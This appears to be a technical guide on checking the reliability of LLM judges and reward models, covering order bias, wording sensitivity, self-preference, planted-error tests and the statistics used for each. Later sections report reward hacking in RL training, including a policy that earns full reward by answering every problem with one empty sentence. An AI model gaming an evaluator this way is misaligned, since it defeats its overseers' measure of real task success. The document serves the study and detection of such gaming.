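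## Extra checks for an AI judge

A reward model normally reads one prompt and one response, and gives practically the same score each time. A prompted judge often compares two answers, and its verdict can depend on their order and on how its instructions are worded. Random sampling, the judge's own knowledge and a possible preference for answers it wrote itself can also affect the verdict. Unless the tester checks for each of these, a change they cause can look like a reaction to an edit.

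### Chance variation between runs

The simplest check is to run the judge several times on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) did this with three open models on MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two chatbots' conversations or declares a tie. The most stable model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.56, well below the usual standard of 0.8.

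This variation is the baseline for every other test. If a judge changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the input stays the same, and on 24% after a rewording, only about 4 percentage points are due to the rewording.

A tester can remove most of the variation by setting the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words) to 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier warn that this lowers accuracy, but on their summary benchmark the loss was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, within one standard deviation of the single-run results. They have better evidence for taking a majority vote over three runs, which raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

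For numerical scores, the tester can average the runs. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions five times each. The reliability of a single grade, roughly the share of the variation that reflects real differences between solutions, was 0.748, and that of the five-run average was 0.937. An old formula from psychology, the Spearman-Brown formula, predicts the same gain from the single-run reliability r and the number of runs k:

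reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.748, two runs give 0.86 and three give 0.90, so the first few repeats help most.

A judge passes if the variation between runs is small compared with the differences the tester cares about. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its GPT-4o mini judgements ten times. The averages were stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but their uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

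### The order of the answers

To check for order effects, the tester shows the judge each pair twice and swaps the answers the second time. The check goes back to the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench. Here are invented results for 100 pairs of answers, X and Y:

| Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Pairs | What the verdicts follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 40 | The answer |
| Y | Y | 30 | The answer |
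| X | Y | 24 | The first position |
| Y | X | 6 | The second position |

The judge picks the same answer in both orders on 70 pairs and the same position on 30, so its flip rate is 30%. Another common measure, position bias, is how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. Each consistent pair gives the first position one win in two verdicts. The 24 pairs where the judge picks the first position both times add two wins each, and the 6 where it picks the second add none. The first position therefore wins 118 of 200 verdicts, or 59%, and the position bias is 0.09. If the 30 inconsistent pairs had split 15 to 15, the bias would be 0, but the judge would be just as unreliable on individual pairs.

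Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend calling a judge reliable only if its position bias is below 0.10. The invented judge would pass, so a tester should report the flip rate as well. Across the 21 judges they studied, position bias on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer models did not always have less bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, but GPT-5.4 had 0.083. Among the 16 judges they also tested for consistency, the median flip rate was about 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct.

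Other studies report much higher rates. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of cases on average when the order of the answers was swapped, and the best judge did so in 24%. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset. The choice of pairs probably explains part of the spread, because the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

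The direction of the bias can also differ between tasks. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave 329 order-dependent verdicts on summaries, of which 273 favoured the second position and 27 the first. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), with the same model as judge, the answer shown first won on 21 of 29 questions. A tester therefore can't measure the bias on one task and subtract it from the results on another.

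A judge can give the same verdict on every repeat and still be affected by the order of the answers. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four small open models with sampling turned off. Repeating a comparison in the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the model. In Norman and colleagues' study, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but also had the largest position bias.

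When a verdict flips, it is safest to count the pair as undecided. Shaik and colleagues found that on pairs where the verdict flipped, the first verdict was correct 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing. On the other pairs, it was correct 60% to 69% of the time.

The order in which the judge sees the two answers is especially important in corruption tests. If the damaged answer always comes second, a judge that always picks the first answer will get a perfect score. The tester should count an error as detected only if the judge prefers the original in both orders. A judge that guessed independently each time would then succeed in 25% of cases, not 50%.

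Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem but can introduce a similar one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a judge's score can depend on the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores or the criteria. The tester can shuffle the lists and average the scores.

### The wording of the instructions

A tester can also reword the judge's instructions without changing the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) did this with 25 judges and 880 items, giving each item two instructions that differed only in wording. It compared each judge's agreement across the two wordings with its agreement when an identical prompt was repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss exceeded the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect.

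This comparison can make a noisy judge look robust. Suppose one judge gives the same verdict 98% of the time when a prompt is repeated and 92% when it is reworded, a loss of 6 points. Another scores 70% and 67%, a loss of only 3 points, but its verdicts are much less dependable. *JudgeSense* found a real case in which a judge running inside an agent harness (software that lets a model work in several steps) seemed less sensitive to wording than the same model called directly, because its agreement on repeated prompts had fallen even further than its agreement on reworded ones. The results should therefore include both agreement rates.

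Average scores can also hide the effect. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied the judge's instructions in Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark. Telling the judge to prioritise accuracy changed the outcome on 6.7 percentage points more prompts than rerunning it unchanged, but the overall score barely moved. Some verdicts were expected to change because the new instruction altered what the judge should value. A larger edit, which asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, changed the outcome on 28.2 percentage points more prompts than rerunning, but the overall score fell by only 4.09 points.

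A judge passes if its verdicts rarely change when the same instruction is run twice, and change no more often when the instruction is reworded with the same meaning.

### Favouring its own answers

A judge that prefers its own answer to a better one may be biased towards its own writing, or it may be unable to tell which answer is better, since it got the question wrong itself. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with a control. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference. If the judge is more likely to vote for its own answer than for the replacement, that is a sign of self-preference.

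On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, for example, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65% chance of winning and other models' wrong answers about 42%, a self-preference of 23 points. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 0.3 points.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies and found that judges' uncertainty on hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. The share varied widely between judges, and some of the larger models still showed a clear bias. The models are also old, and the strongest ones made few mistakes to study (Llama 3.3 70B made 58 on MMLU). A tester should therefore repeat the check on their own judge. The judge passes if it picks its own inferior answers no more often than equally inferior answers from other models.

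### Prior knowledge

A judge that compares a summary with a source should go by the source, even if the source is wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether GPT-4o-mini did this. They used claims from Wikipedia, along with articles altered to support a false version of each claim. For example, if an article gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the altered version gives 1952, a judge working from the altered version should treat a summary that gives 1952 as supported and one that gives 1932 as unsupported, although 1932 is the true date.

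Ramprasad and Wallace found that GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary above the supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles. This rose to 3.1% with the altered articles, where the unsupported summary agreed with what the model had learned in training. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries also shrank.

The effect is real but small, since the wrong summary won in only about 3% of cases. Some of the reversals may be fair if traces of the original fact remained in the altered articles. But the errors will be concentrated where the source contradicts the judge's knowledge, such as in fiction or documents about recently changed facts. A judge passes if its error rate is about the same for original and altered sources.

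### Planted errors

The checks so far show whether irrelevant things affect a verdict. To test whether the judge notices real mistakes, a tester can plant known errors and count how many it catches. Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) built a large test of this kind in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then rewrote its answers to introduce 22 kinds of flaw, from spelling mistakes to wrong formulas. Students reviewed the flawed versions. The final set contains 1,884 flawed answers and 516 with harmless edits.

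The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo, the best of the judges at scoring or comparing answers without a reference, detected each type of damage. The last column shows how often it reacted to a harmless edit, where the ideal rate is zero.

| Judge's task | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 27% | 33% | 29% | 78% | 17% |
| Explain, then score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
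| Explain, then score with a rubric | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| Explain, then compare two answers | 23% | 54% | 33% | 65% | 26% |
| Compare on one named quality | 36% | 56% | 41% | 73% | 29% |
| Score against a reference answer | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

Without a reference answer, the judge missed most of the damage except in reasoning tasks. Sometimes it described an error in its explanation but didn't lower the score. Counting those cases as successes improved the results only slightly.

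The last column is needed to interpret the others. In the reference test, a judge counted as noticing an error if it withheld full marks. Llama-3-70B-Instruct noticed 95% to 99% of the errors by this standard, but mostly because it marked harshly. It also withheld full marks from 87% of the harmlessly edited answers.

Current judges probably miss fewer errors than these figures suggest. Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released the same year as the checklist, picked the correct answer on JudgeBench 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 96% of the time. But JudgeBench compares complete answers, and a single planted error can be harder to spot. Newer toolkits such as *MAWILE* and Dev and colleagues' harness help testers build planted-error tests for a particular judge and task.

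### An answer with no content

As a control, the tester can give the judge an empty response, or a few general words that would suit any question, as the answer to several prompts. The judge passes if this answer gets the lowest possible score and loses to any genuine attempt, whichever of the two the judge sees first. The tester can also add the same general words to the end of a real answer, which should not raise its score.

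UniEval failed this control by scoring text with no content above real summaries. GPT-4o-mini did well, but only on the few fixed phrases that Ramprasad and Wallace tried. The control matters most for judges used in training, because a policy could learn to give the same empty answer to every prompt.

### Whether rubrics and longer reasoning help

When Doddapaneni and colleagues added a rubric for scoring single answers, the share of factual errors noticed fell from 46% to 27%, but reactions to harmless edits fell even more, from 29% to 4%. The margin between the two therefore grew from 17 to 23 points. It also grew for instruction and reasoning errors, though not for writing flaws. The rubric had only three possible scores, so a small flaw often couldn't change the result. Widening the scale to five points helped slightly.

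Telling the judge which quality to assess, such as factual accuracy, helped it compare two answers. Giving it only detailed rules did not help, and the share of factual errors it detected fell from 54% to 37%. Adding the rules to an instruction that named the quality made little difference. A short instruction about what to look for may therefore help more than a long list of rules.

The evidence on asking a judge for an explanation is just as mixed. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its assessment before scoring, the share of factual errors it detected rose from 33% to 46%, but its reactions to harmless edits rose almost as much, from 17% to 29%. The explanation seems mainly to have made the judge more likely to change its score. It also detected slightly fewer reasoning errors, even though an explanation might seem most useful for those.

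Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that judges favoured their own answers less when they reasoned step by step first. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated this with their control, the bias fell for some judges but rose for several Qwen models. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning didn't make judges more consistent or bring their ratings closer to human ratings. But two of their three judges were models trained to reason before answering, so the extra instruction may have added little.

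None of this shows whether the built-in reasoning of current models helps. Norman and colleagues switched it off in seven of their judges, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to keep the comparison fair and to stop long reasoning from cutting off the verdict, so their figures for order effects may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. A tester should run the checks with the same reasoning setting, rubric and instructions that the judge will use in practice.

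## Turning score changes into a verdict

A test produces one score change for each altered text. To judge the evaluator, the tester has to summarise these changes in a few numbers, and which numbers they choose can affect the verdict.

### Four ways to summarise the shifts

The mean shift shows whether a change pushes scores up or down overall. Rises and falls cancel out in the mean, so the tester should also report the average size of the shifts, ignoring direction. Both figures are in the evaluator's own units, so they are hard to compare across evaluators.

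A common way to compare raw scores across models is to map them to a range from 0 to 1, as *reWordBench* does with the σ function from the Bradley-Terry model, but this makes the size of a fall depend on where it starts. A fall from 6 to 4 becomes 0.016, while a fall from 1 to −1 becomes 0.46, although both are two points. Since the offset of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, adding 5 to all of them would change the result without changing which responses the model prefers.

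A better unit is the standard deviation of scores among answers to one prompt. To estimate it, the tester draws, say, 16 responses from the policy and scores them. If a rewording adds 0.3 to a score and the standard deviation is 0.5, the shift is 0.6 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normal, that lifts an average response above about 73% of the others. If the standard deviation is 5, the same shift lifts it above only about 52%. This unit suits over-optimisation because best-of-n also chooses among answers to one prompt.

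Dividing a score change by the spread of scores for the policy's answers to the same question is misleading when that spread is unusually small or large. On an easy question, the policy may give almost the same answer every time, so the spread is tiny and a trivial change looks enormous. If an evaluator reacts strongly to wording, its scores for differently worded answers will vary widely. Dividing by that large spread makes its reaction to a rewording look small, which can hide the fault the tester is looking for.

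Preference flips can be counted without a unit for score changes, but the flip rate depends on how close the two scores in each pair are. If a rewording moves one response's score by 0.3, it can flip a pair that was 0.1 apart but not one that was 2 apart. A test set full of near ties will therefore give almost any evaluator a high flip rate.

Comparing evaluators by how much accuracy they lose favours those that started with less. On reWordBench's safety items, a reward model trained to score paraphrases alike lost 5.8 points, while a standard one lost 9.2. But the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate both before the changes (78.9% against 84.6%) and after them (73.1% against 75.3%). On ordinary chat items it also started lower but finished higher, at 82.6% against 78.3%. Distinguishing these two cases requires the accuracy after the change, not just the loss.

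### Reading the two tests together

An evaluator that gives every text a 5 passes every rewording test, because its scores never change, and fails every corruption test. One that deducts a point for any edit does the reverse. Neither can tell a rewording from a corruption, and the tester can directly measure how well an evaluator does so.

The tester makes a reworded version and a corrupted version of each text. The joint measure, J, is the chance that the corruption lowers the score more than the rewording does, with ties counting as half:

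J = P(corruption shift < rewording shift) + ½ P(the shifts are equal)

Both of the useless evaluators get a J of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect one gets 1. Both shifts start from the same original score, so that score cancels out and J is how often the evaluator scores the reworded version above the corrupted one. The scale and offset of the evaluator's scores therefore don't matter.

Papers rarely print the score of every text, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate. If the shifts are independent and normally distributed, with means m and standard deviations s:

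J ≈ Φ((m of rewording − m of corruption) / √(s² of rewording + s² of corruption))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table applies this calculation to the PRM-BiasBench figures in *Reward Under Attack*, with rephrasing as the rewording and an invented assumption as the corruption. For Qwen, the means differ by 0.77 and the square root is 0.351, so z is 2.19 and J is about 0.99.

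| Model | Rephrasing: mean (s) | Invented assumption: mean (s) | J if normal | J if shifts are all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.78 (0.35) | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | −0.02 (0.05) | −0.15 (0.30) | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The real distributions are not normal. Qwen's shifts for invented assumptions have one peak at −1 and another near 0. To show how much the shape matters, the last column keeps the same means and standard deviations but assumes that some scores fall by a fixed amount and the rest don't change. For Qwen, 83% of the scores would fall by 0.94 and 17% would not change. The comparison would be right half the time on that 17%, so J would be 0.83 + 0.085, or about 0.92. For Skywork, only 20% would fall, by 0.75. Qwen has the higher J under both assumptions, but a J of 0.92 means eight times as many mistakes as a J of 0.99. When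 the individual scores are available, it is better to calculate J directly from them than to estimate it.

J also depends on which pair of edits the tester uses. The normal estimate for Skywork rises from 0.67 to 0.92 if the pair includes changed numbers in the question instead of the invented assumption. J doesn't measure the size of the rewording shift. If rewording lowers every score by 2 and corruption lowers every score by 2.1, J is a perfect 1, although a policy could gain almost as much from phrasing as from being right. The tester should report the size of the rewording shift, measured in spreads, alongside J.

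### Ruling out chance

Suppose an evaluator ranks 160 of 200 pairs correctly. After a paraphrase, 24 pairs flip from right to wrong and 10 flip from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 80% to 73%. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 34 pairs that flipped. If the paraphrase had no overall effect on accuracy, about half of those pairs should have flipped in each direction.

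McNemar statistic = (24 − 10)² / (24 + 10) = 196 / 34 = 5.76

The probability (p) of getting a value this large by chance alone is about 0.016. An exact calculation, which is more reliable with so few flips, gives 0.024. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

But a tester who ran all 28 of reWordBench's changes would expect one or two p-values below 0.05 even if none of the changes had an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 28, or about 0.0018. The paraphrase result does not meet this limit, which would require a split of at least 27 to 7 with 34 flips.

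McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between flips in one direction and flips in the other. If the 34 flips had split 17 to 17, the statistic would be 0, even though the evaluator would still have changed its preference on 17% of pairs. In a rewording test, flips in either direction are faults. If a reward model always gives the same text the same score, none of the flips come from random variation in scoring, but the flip rate beyond the tested pairs is still uncertain. With 34 flips in 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 23%.

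A low p-value doesn't make an effect important either. The same 24 and 10 flips among 2,000 pairs would give the same p-value, but accuracy would fall by only 0.7 points. The test also treats every pair as independent. Five paraphrases of one pair are likely to flip together, so the tester should combine them into one result per prompt before counting flips.

### Starting only from pairs the evaluator got right

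Some papers, including *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, test only the pairs that the evaluator ranked correctly before the change. In the example above, that leaves 160 pairs, of which 24 become wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85%, a loss of 15 points instead of 7, because the selection excludes the pairs that were wrong before the change, including the 10 that became correct.

The distortion is worst for a poor evaluator. If an evaluator's preferences depend entirely on accidents of wording, it is right on half of all pairs both before and after paraphrasing, so paraphrasing does not lower its overall accuracy. But on the pairs it first got right, its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because it got them right by chance and has only an even chance of getting each one right again after rewording. This effect is called regression to the mean.

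reWordBench avoids the problem by measuring accuracy over every pair to which a change applies. The flip rate is less affected than accuracy. In the example, 15% of the right pairs flipped and 25% of the wrong ones, so the selection would even make the evaluator look slightly more stable than it is. A tester who has a reason to study only correct judgements, such as a search for attacks that break them, can give an ordinary paraphrase to the same pairs and report how much more damage the attack does.

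### Reward Auditor

 

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, combine a paired test with a measure of size and a correction for multiple tests. Their procedure has six steps:

1. For each pair, calculate the model's confidence in the right choice, σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), before and after the change. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 counts, although the preference does not flip.
2. State the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that confidence does not change on average, and the alternative is that it falls.
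3. Calculate t, the mean fall divided by (s / √N), where s is the standard deviation of the falls and N is the number of pairs.
4. Flip the sign of each fall at random, recalculate t, and repeat this B times. If c of the random values are at least as large as the real one, p = (c + 1) / (B + 1). With 4 such values in 999 repeats, p is 0.005.
5. Calculate the effect size, d, which is the mean fall divided by s.
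6. Correct for the number of changes tested, and fail the model on a change only if the result is significant and d exceeds a margin, m, that the user chooses.

For the correction, they adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k / L, where L is the number of tests. With ten tests and k = 4, the limit is 0.02, compared with 0.005 under Bonferroni. Their version relaxes the limit for groups of changes in which real effects seem more common. Its proof does not guarantee the 5% target. With ten tests, the proof's upper bound on the expected share of false alarms is above 35% even in the best case.

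Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs. The table shows the number of models whose confidence fell significantly on the benchmark's chat items.

| Change | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Prompt: quotation marks added | 2 |
| Prompt: spaces around punctuation | 3 |
| Prompt: random username added | 12 |
| Prompt: random web link added | 13 |
| Prompt: typing errors | 11 |
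| Responses: synonyms | 20 |
| Responses: longer version | 4 |
| Responses: Markdown layout | 9 |
| Responses: translation | 22 |
| Responses: translation with Markdown layout | 11 |

Synonyms and translation did the most harm, and models were much steadier on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. The paper's headline count is less certain, because it has 21 of the 26 models failing on both prompt and response changes, while the results table shows significant falls of both kinds for 15 models and of at least one kind for 22. Some falls may also be justified. In the paper's example of a lengthened answer, the original correctly gives Tuesday, but the longer version concludes Wednesday.

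The effect size, d, measures how consistent a change is more than how harmful it is. If one model's confidence falls by about 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.01, d is 1. If another's falls by 0.5 on a tenth of the pairs and stays the same on the rest, d is only 0.33, though that model is far more dangerous to train on. Confidence also depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so the audit misses any change that shifts both scores equally. Sign-flipping assumes that, without a real effect, rises and falls of the same size are equally likely, which may not hold for skewed data.

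To check whether the audit matters for training, Zang and colleagues took five low-risk and five high-risk reward models and trained two policies with each, one on clean data and one on data with the changes mixed in. GPT-5 preferred the second policy less often when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. For the change in accuracy, the correlation was only −0.26. But choosing models from the two extremes inflates the −0.88. If every low-risk model had ranked above every high-risk one, with random order within each group, the expected correlation would be −0.76.

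### Setting the pass mark in advance

In that experiment, Zang and colleagues set m to the largest non-significant effect size among the ten models. They could only know this value after seeing the results, and it depends on the size of the test, since a larger test makes smaller effects significant. A tester should choose m beforehand, based on what the evaluator will be used for.

A small pilot can supply the limit. If correcting a real mistake raises the score by 0.4 spreads in the pilot, a tester who wants wording to count for at most half as much would set the limit for rewording shifts at 0.2 spreads. For flips, the baseline is how often people's preferences flip on the same reworded pairs, because we can hardly expect an evaluator to be steadier than the readers it replaces. The tester then leaves the pilot texts out of the main test.

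An evaluator should pass only if there is evidence that it meets the limit. Under an ordinary significance test, it can pass because the test was too small to detect a failure. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant falls in the chat audit, yet its average confidence fell under all ten changes. A stricter rule is to pass an evaluator only if the whole confidence interval lies within the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below 5%, an evaluator may flip on no more than 4 of 200 pairs. With fewer than 59 pairs, even zero flips is not enough.

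The tester also has to decide how to combine the tests. If an evaluator must pass all 28 changes, a lucky pass on one cannot make up for a failure on another, but a sound evaluator may fail by bad luck. With an independent 95% chance of passing each test, it would pass all of them only 24% of the time. Testing more pairs per change reduces this risk. The written plan should name the changes, the number of pairs, the treatment of ties and invalid rewordings, and the limits for J and for the rewording shift. The verdict then applies only to those changes and the kind of text tested, for example "fewer than 5% flips on paraphrased English chat answers".

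## Testing a policy's outputs during training

Testers usually run rewording and corruption tests before training, on texts that the policy did not write to score well with the evaluator. The results show how an edit changes the evaluator's score. During training, a tester can make the same edits to the policy's own answers to investigate why its score has risen. Rewording the answers should remove part of the gain if the policy has learned a style that the evaluator rewards, but the gain should remain if the policy has learned to solve more problems.

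### Rewording a trained policy's answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, provided the only reward. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or about one of the year's 30 problems.

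The researchers then gave the policy problems from the 2025 competition and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to the 2025 problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169, or 43%, of that gain. The researchers attribute this part to style and the remaining 57% to content.

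In the same paper's benchmark of ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the score by only 0.02 on average. Those scores come from a larger Skywork model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an evaluator's scores can be stable on ordinary text and much less stable on text from a policy trained against it.

### The missing control

The 43% rests on an assumption about the untrained policy. If rephrasing would also have changed the scores of its solutions, part of the 0.169 has nothing to do with training. The paper doesn't report this control. With it, a tester could compare the gain before rewording with the gain after it:

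share due to wording = 1 − (trained, reworded − untrained, reworded) / (trained − untrained)

The table keeps the paper's three scores and adds invented ones for the untrained policy's reworded solutions.

| Untrained policy, reworded (invented) | Gain left after rewording | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0.346 | 0.126 | 68% |
| 0.246 | 0.226 | 43% |
| 0.226 | 0.246 | 38% |
| 0.181 | 0.291 | 26% |

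The untrained policy's score could rise to 0.346 after rewording if the rewording model tidied up a small model's clumsy writing. A fall to 0.226 would match the benchmark's average fall of 0.02. A fall to 0.181 would mean that rewording had removed about a quarter of the score, as it did for the trained policy. It would then be doubtful whether the trained policy had learned anything about style. The control requires one more batch of rewordings, and without it the true share could be well above or below 43%.

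Faulty rewordings could also explain some of the drop. Most of the trained policy's solutions were wrong, and a model that rephrases a wrong derivation may correct it or hide a gap in it. The paper describes an audit for its benchmark but gives no error rate for the rewordings of these solutions.

### What survives rewording

Calling the other 57% of the gain "content" overstates the result, because the experiment shows only that this part doesn't depend on the wording. Rewording doesn't change the number of steps, their order, the methods or the false claims. The researchers describe the trained policy's work as elaborate but flawed. A policy that has learned to add impressive but useless steps will keep the reward for them after someone rephrases each step.

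Accuracy was 4% or less, so hardly any of the gain can come from solved problems. The policy may have learned to get further into a problem before going wrong, but the researchers didn't measure that. So even with the missing control, the share of the gain due to wording would be only a lower bound on the share due to reward hacking.

Further edits could narrow down the cause. The tester could delete steps that contribute nothing to the result, or pair each solution with a different problem. If deleting the useless steps removes the trained policy's advantage, the advantage came from padding.

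### A policy that wrote one sentence

The researchers repeated the training with a different process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." As in PRM-BiasBench, the reward was the process reward model's lowest step score. The policy's answer got full marks because it made no claims and so contained no errors.

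The paper reports no rewording test for this policy. A reworded output such as "Let's take this problem one step at a time" contains no errors either and would probably score close to 1. Rewording would then remove almost none of the gain, so the test would attribute nearly all of it to content. A tester who relied on rewording alone would find a problem in the Skywork run but not in this one, even though this policy no longer solved anything.

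Most corruption tests would not help, because the sentence has no figure to change and no step to remove. Changing the numbers in the problem would be more informative. In PRM-BiasBench, that change lowered this reward model's scores for real solutions by 0.85 on average. The empty sentence would probably keep its score, because it fits any numbers. Simpler checks would also have caught the collapse. A tester could count the responses that are identical across problems, or those that contain no final number, since every AIME answer is a whole number.

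### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose a test for use throughout training. It compares how much an answer's score depends on format with how much it depends on content. For each answer, the tester makes five versions with a different format and five with different content, and calculates:

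format sensitivity = original score − average score of the format versions

content sensitivity = original score − average score of the content versions

G = format sensitivity / (format sensitivity + content sensitivity + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The format edits turn paragraphs into bullet points, remove headings or otherwise change the layout, and keep the number of tokens within 5% of the original. The content edits paraphrase the text or extract its key information, and keep the layout. The test flags an answer as gaming the judge if G is above 0.6. Suppose an answer scores 8, its format versions average 7 and its content versions average 7.5. The format sensitivity is 1 and the content sensitivity is 0.5, so G is 0.67 and the test flags the answer.

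reWordBench and *Reward Under Attack* treat paraphrasing as a harmless edit. Akter and colleagues treat it as a change of content, so they count a fall in score as evidence that the original score depended on content. Their own audit undermines this, because it accepts a paraphrase only if the paraphrase and the original entail each other, and so make the same claims.

Measuring content sensitivity with paraphrases can reverse the test's verdict. Rephrasing lowered the Skywork-trained policy's score by 0.169, which was interpreted in that study as a sign of reward hacking. In the Evaluator Stress Test, the same fall would raise the content sensitivity and lower G, making the policy less likely to be flagged. A judge that rightly ignores paraphrases can cause the opposite error. Its content sensitivity is close to zero, so even a trivial reaction to format is enough to trigger a flag. For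 example, a format sensitivity of 0.02 and a content sensitivity of 0.005 give a G of 0.8. Replacing the paraphrases with real corruptions, such as a wrong figure or a missing step, would fix this.

G also doesn't stay in its stated range of 0 to 1. In the paper's own example of format exploitation, the format sensitivity is +0.31 and the content sensitivity is −0.12, so G is 0.31 / 0.19, or about 1.63. The appendices don't mention any clipping. A value of 1.63 still leads to a flag, but when the two sensitivities nearly cancel, a small change can reverse the result. With a format sensitivity of +0.10 and a content sensitivity of −0.09, G is +10 and the test flags the answer, but if the content sensitivity is −0.11 instead, G is −10 and the answer passes. A tester could set negative sensitivities to zero before dividing, and require a minimum format sensitivity before flagging anything.

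Adding a feature to an output and removing it also test different things. In the experiments on summaries, adding bullet points and headings raised scores by 0.23 on average. This shows that the judge favours such formatting, but not that the policy had exploited it. To test for exploitation, the tester has to remove the formatting that the policy produced and see whether the output's score falls.

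Akter and colleagues also present a proof that a high G guarantees a gap between the judge's score and true quality. The last step of the proof drops a term, the judge's score for the reformatted answer minus that answer's true quality. This is valid only if the judge doesn't underrate the reformatted answer, which they don't show.

The data on validity audits are more useful. The audits required a cosine similarity above 0.85 between each edited version and its original, and an entailment probability above 0.7 in both directions. More than 90% of the edited versions passed, and people judged about 87% of a sample equivalent to the originals. Tightening the limits to 0.90 and 0.85 raised the detector's precision (the share of its flags that were right) from 74.2% to 80.1%, but lowered its recall (the share of real cases it flagged) from 78.6% to 71.3%. Looser limits lowered precision and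 raised recall. A tester with few people to follow up the flags would do better with the stricter limits.

### Tracking agreement with people

Akter and colleagues use the stress test alongside two other detectors. One detects correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. The other measures the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). When they trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, this correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama-3-70B.

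The tracker raises an alarm when the drop in correlation is more than two standard deviations above the average drop during calibration. It did so at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama-3-70B. Across all experiments, the median alarm came three checkpoints before the policy's win rate in human comparisons fell below 50%.

A developer might not get this much warning in practice. The protocol uses checkpoints 1 to 5 to calibrate the alarm threshold and starts monitoring at checkpoint 6, so anyone following it would have learned of the alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4 only after calibration.

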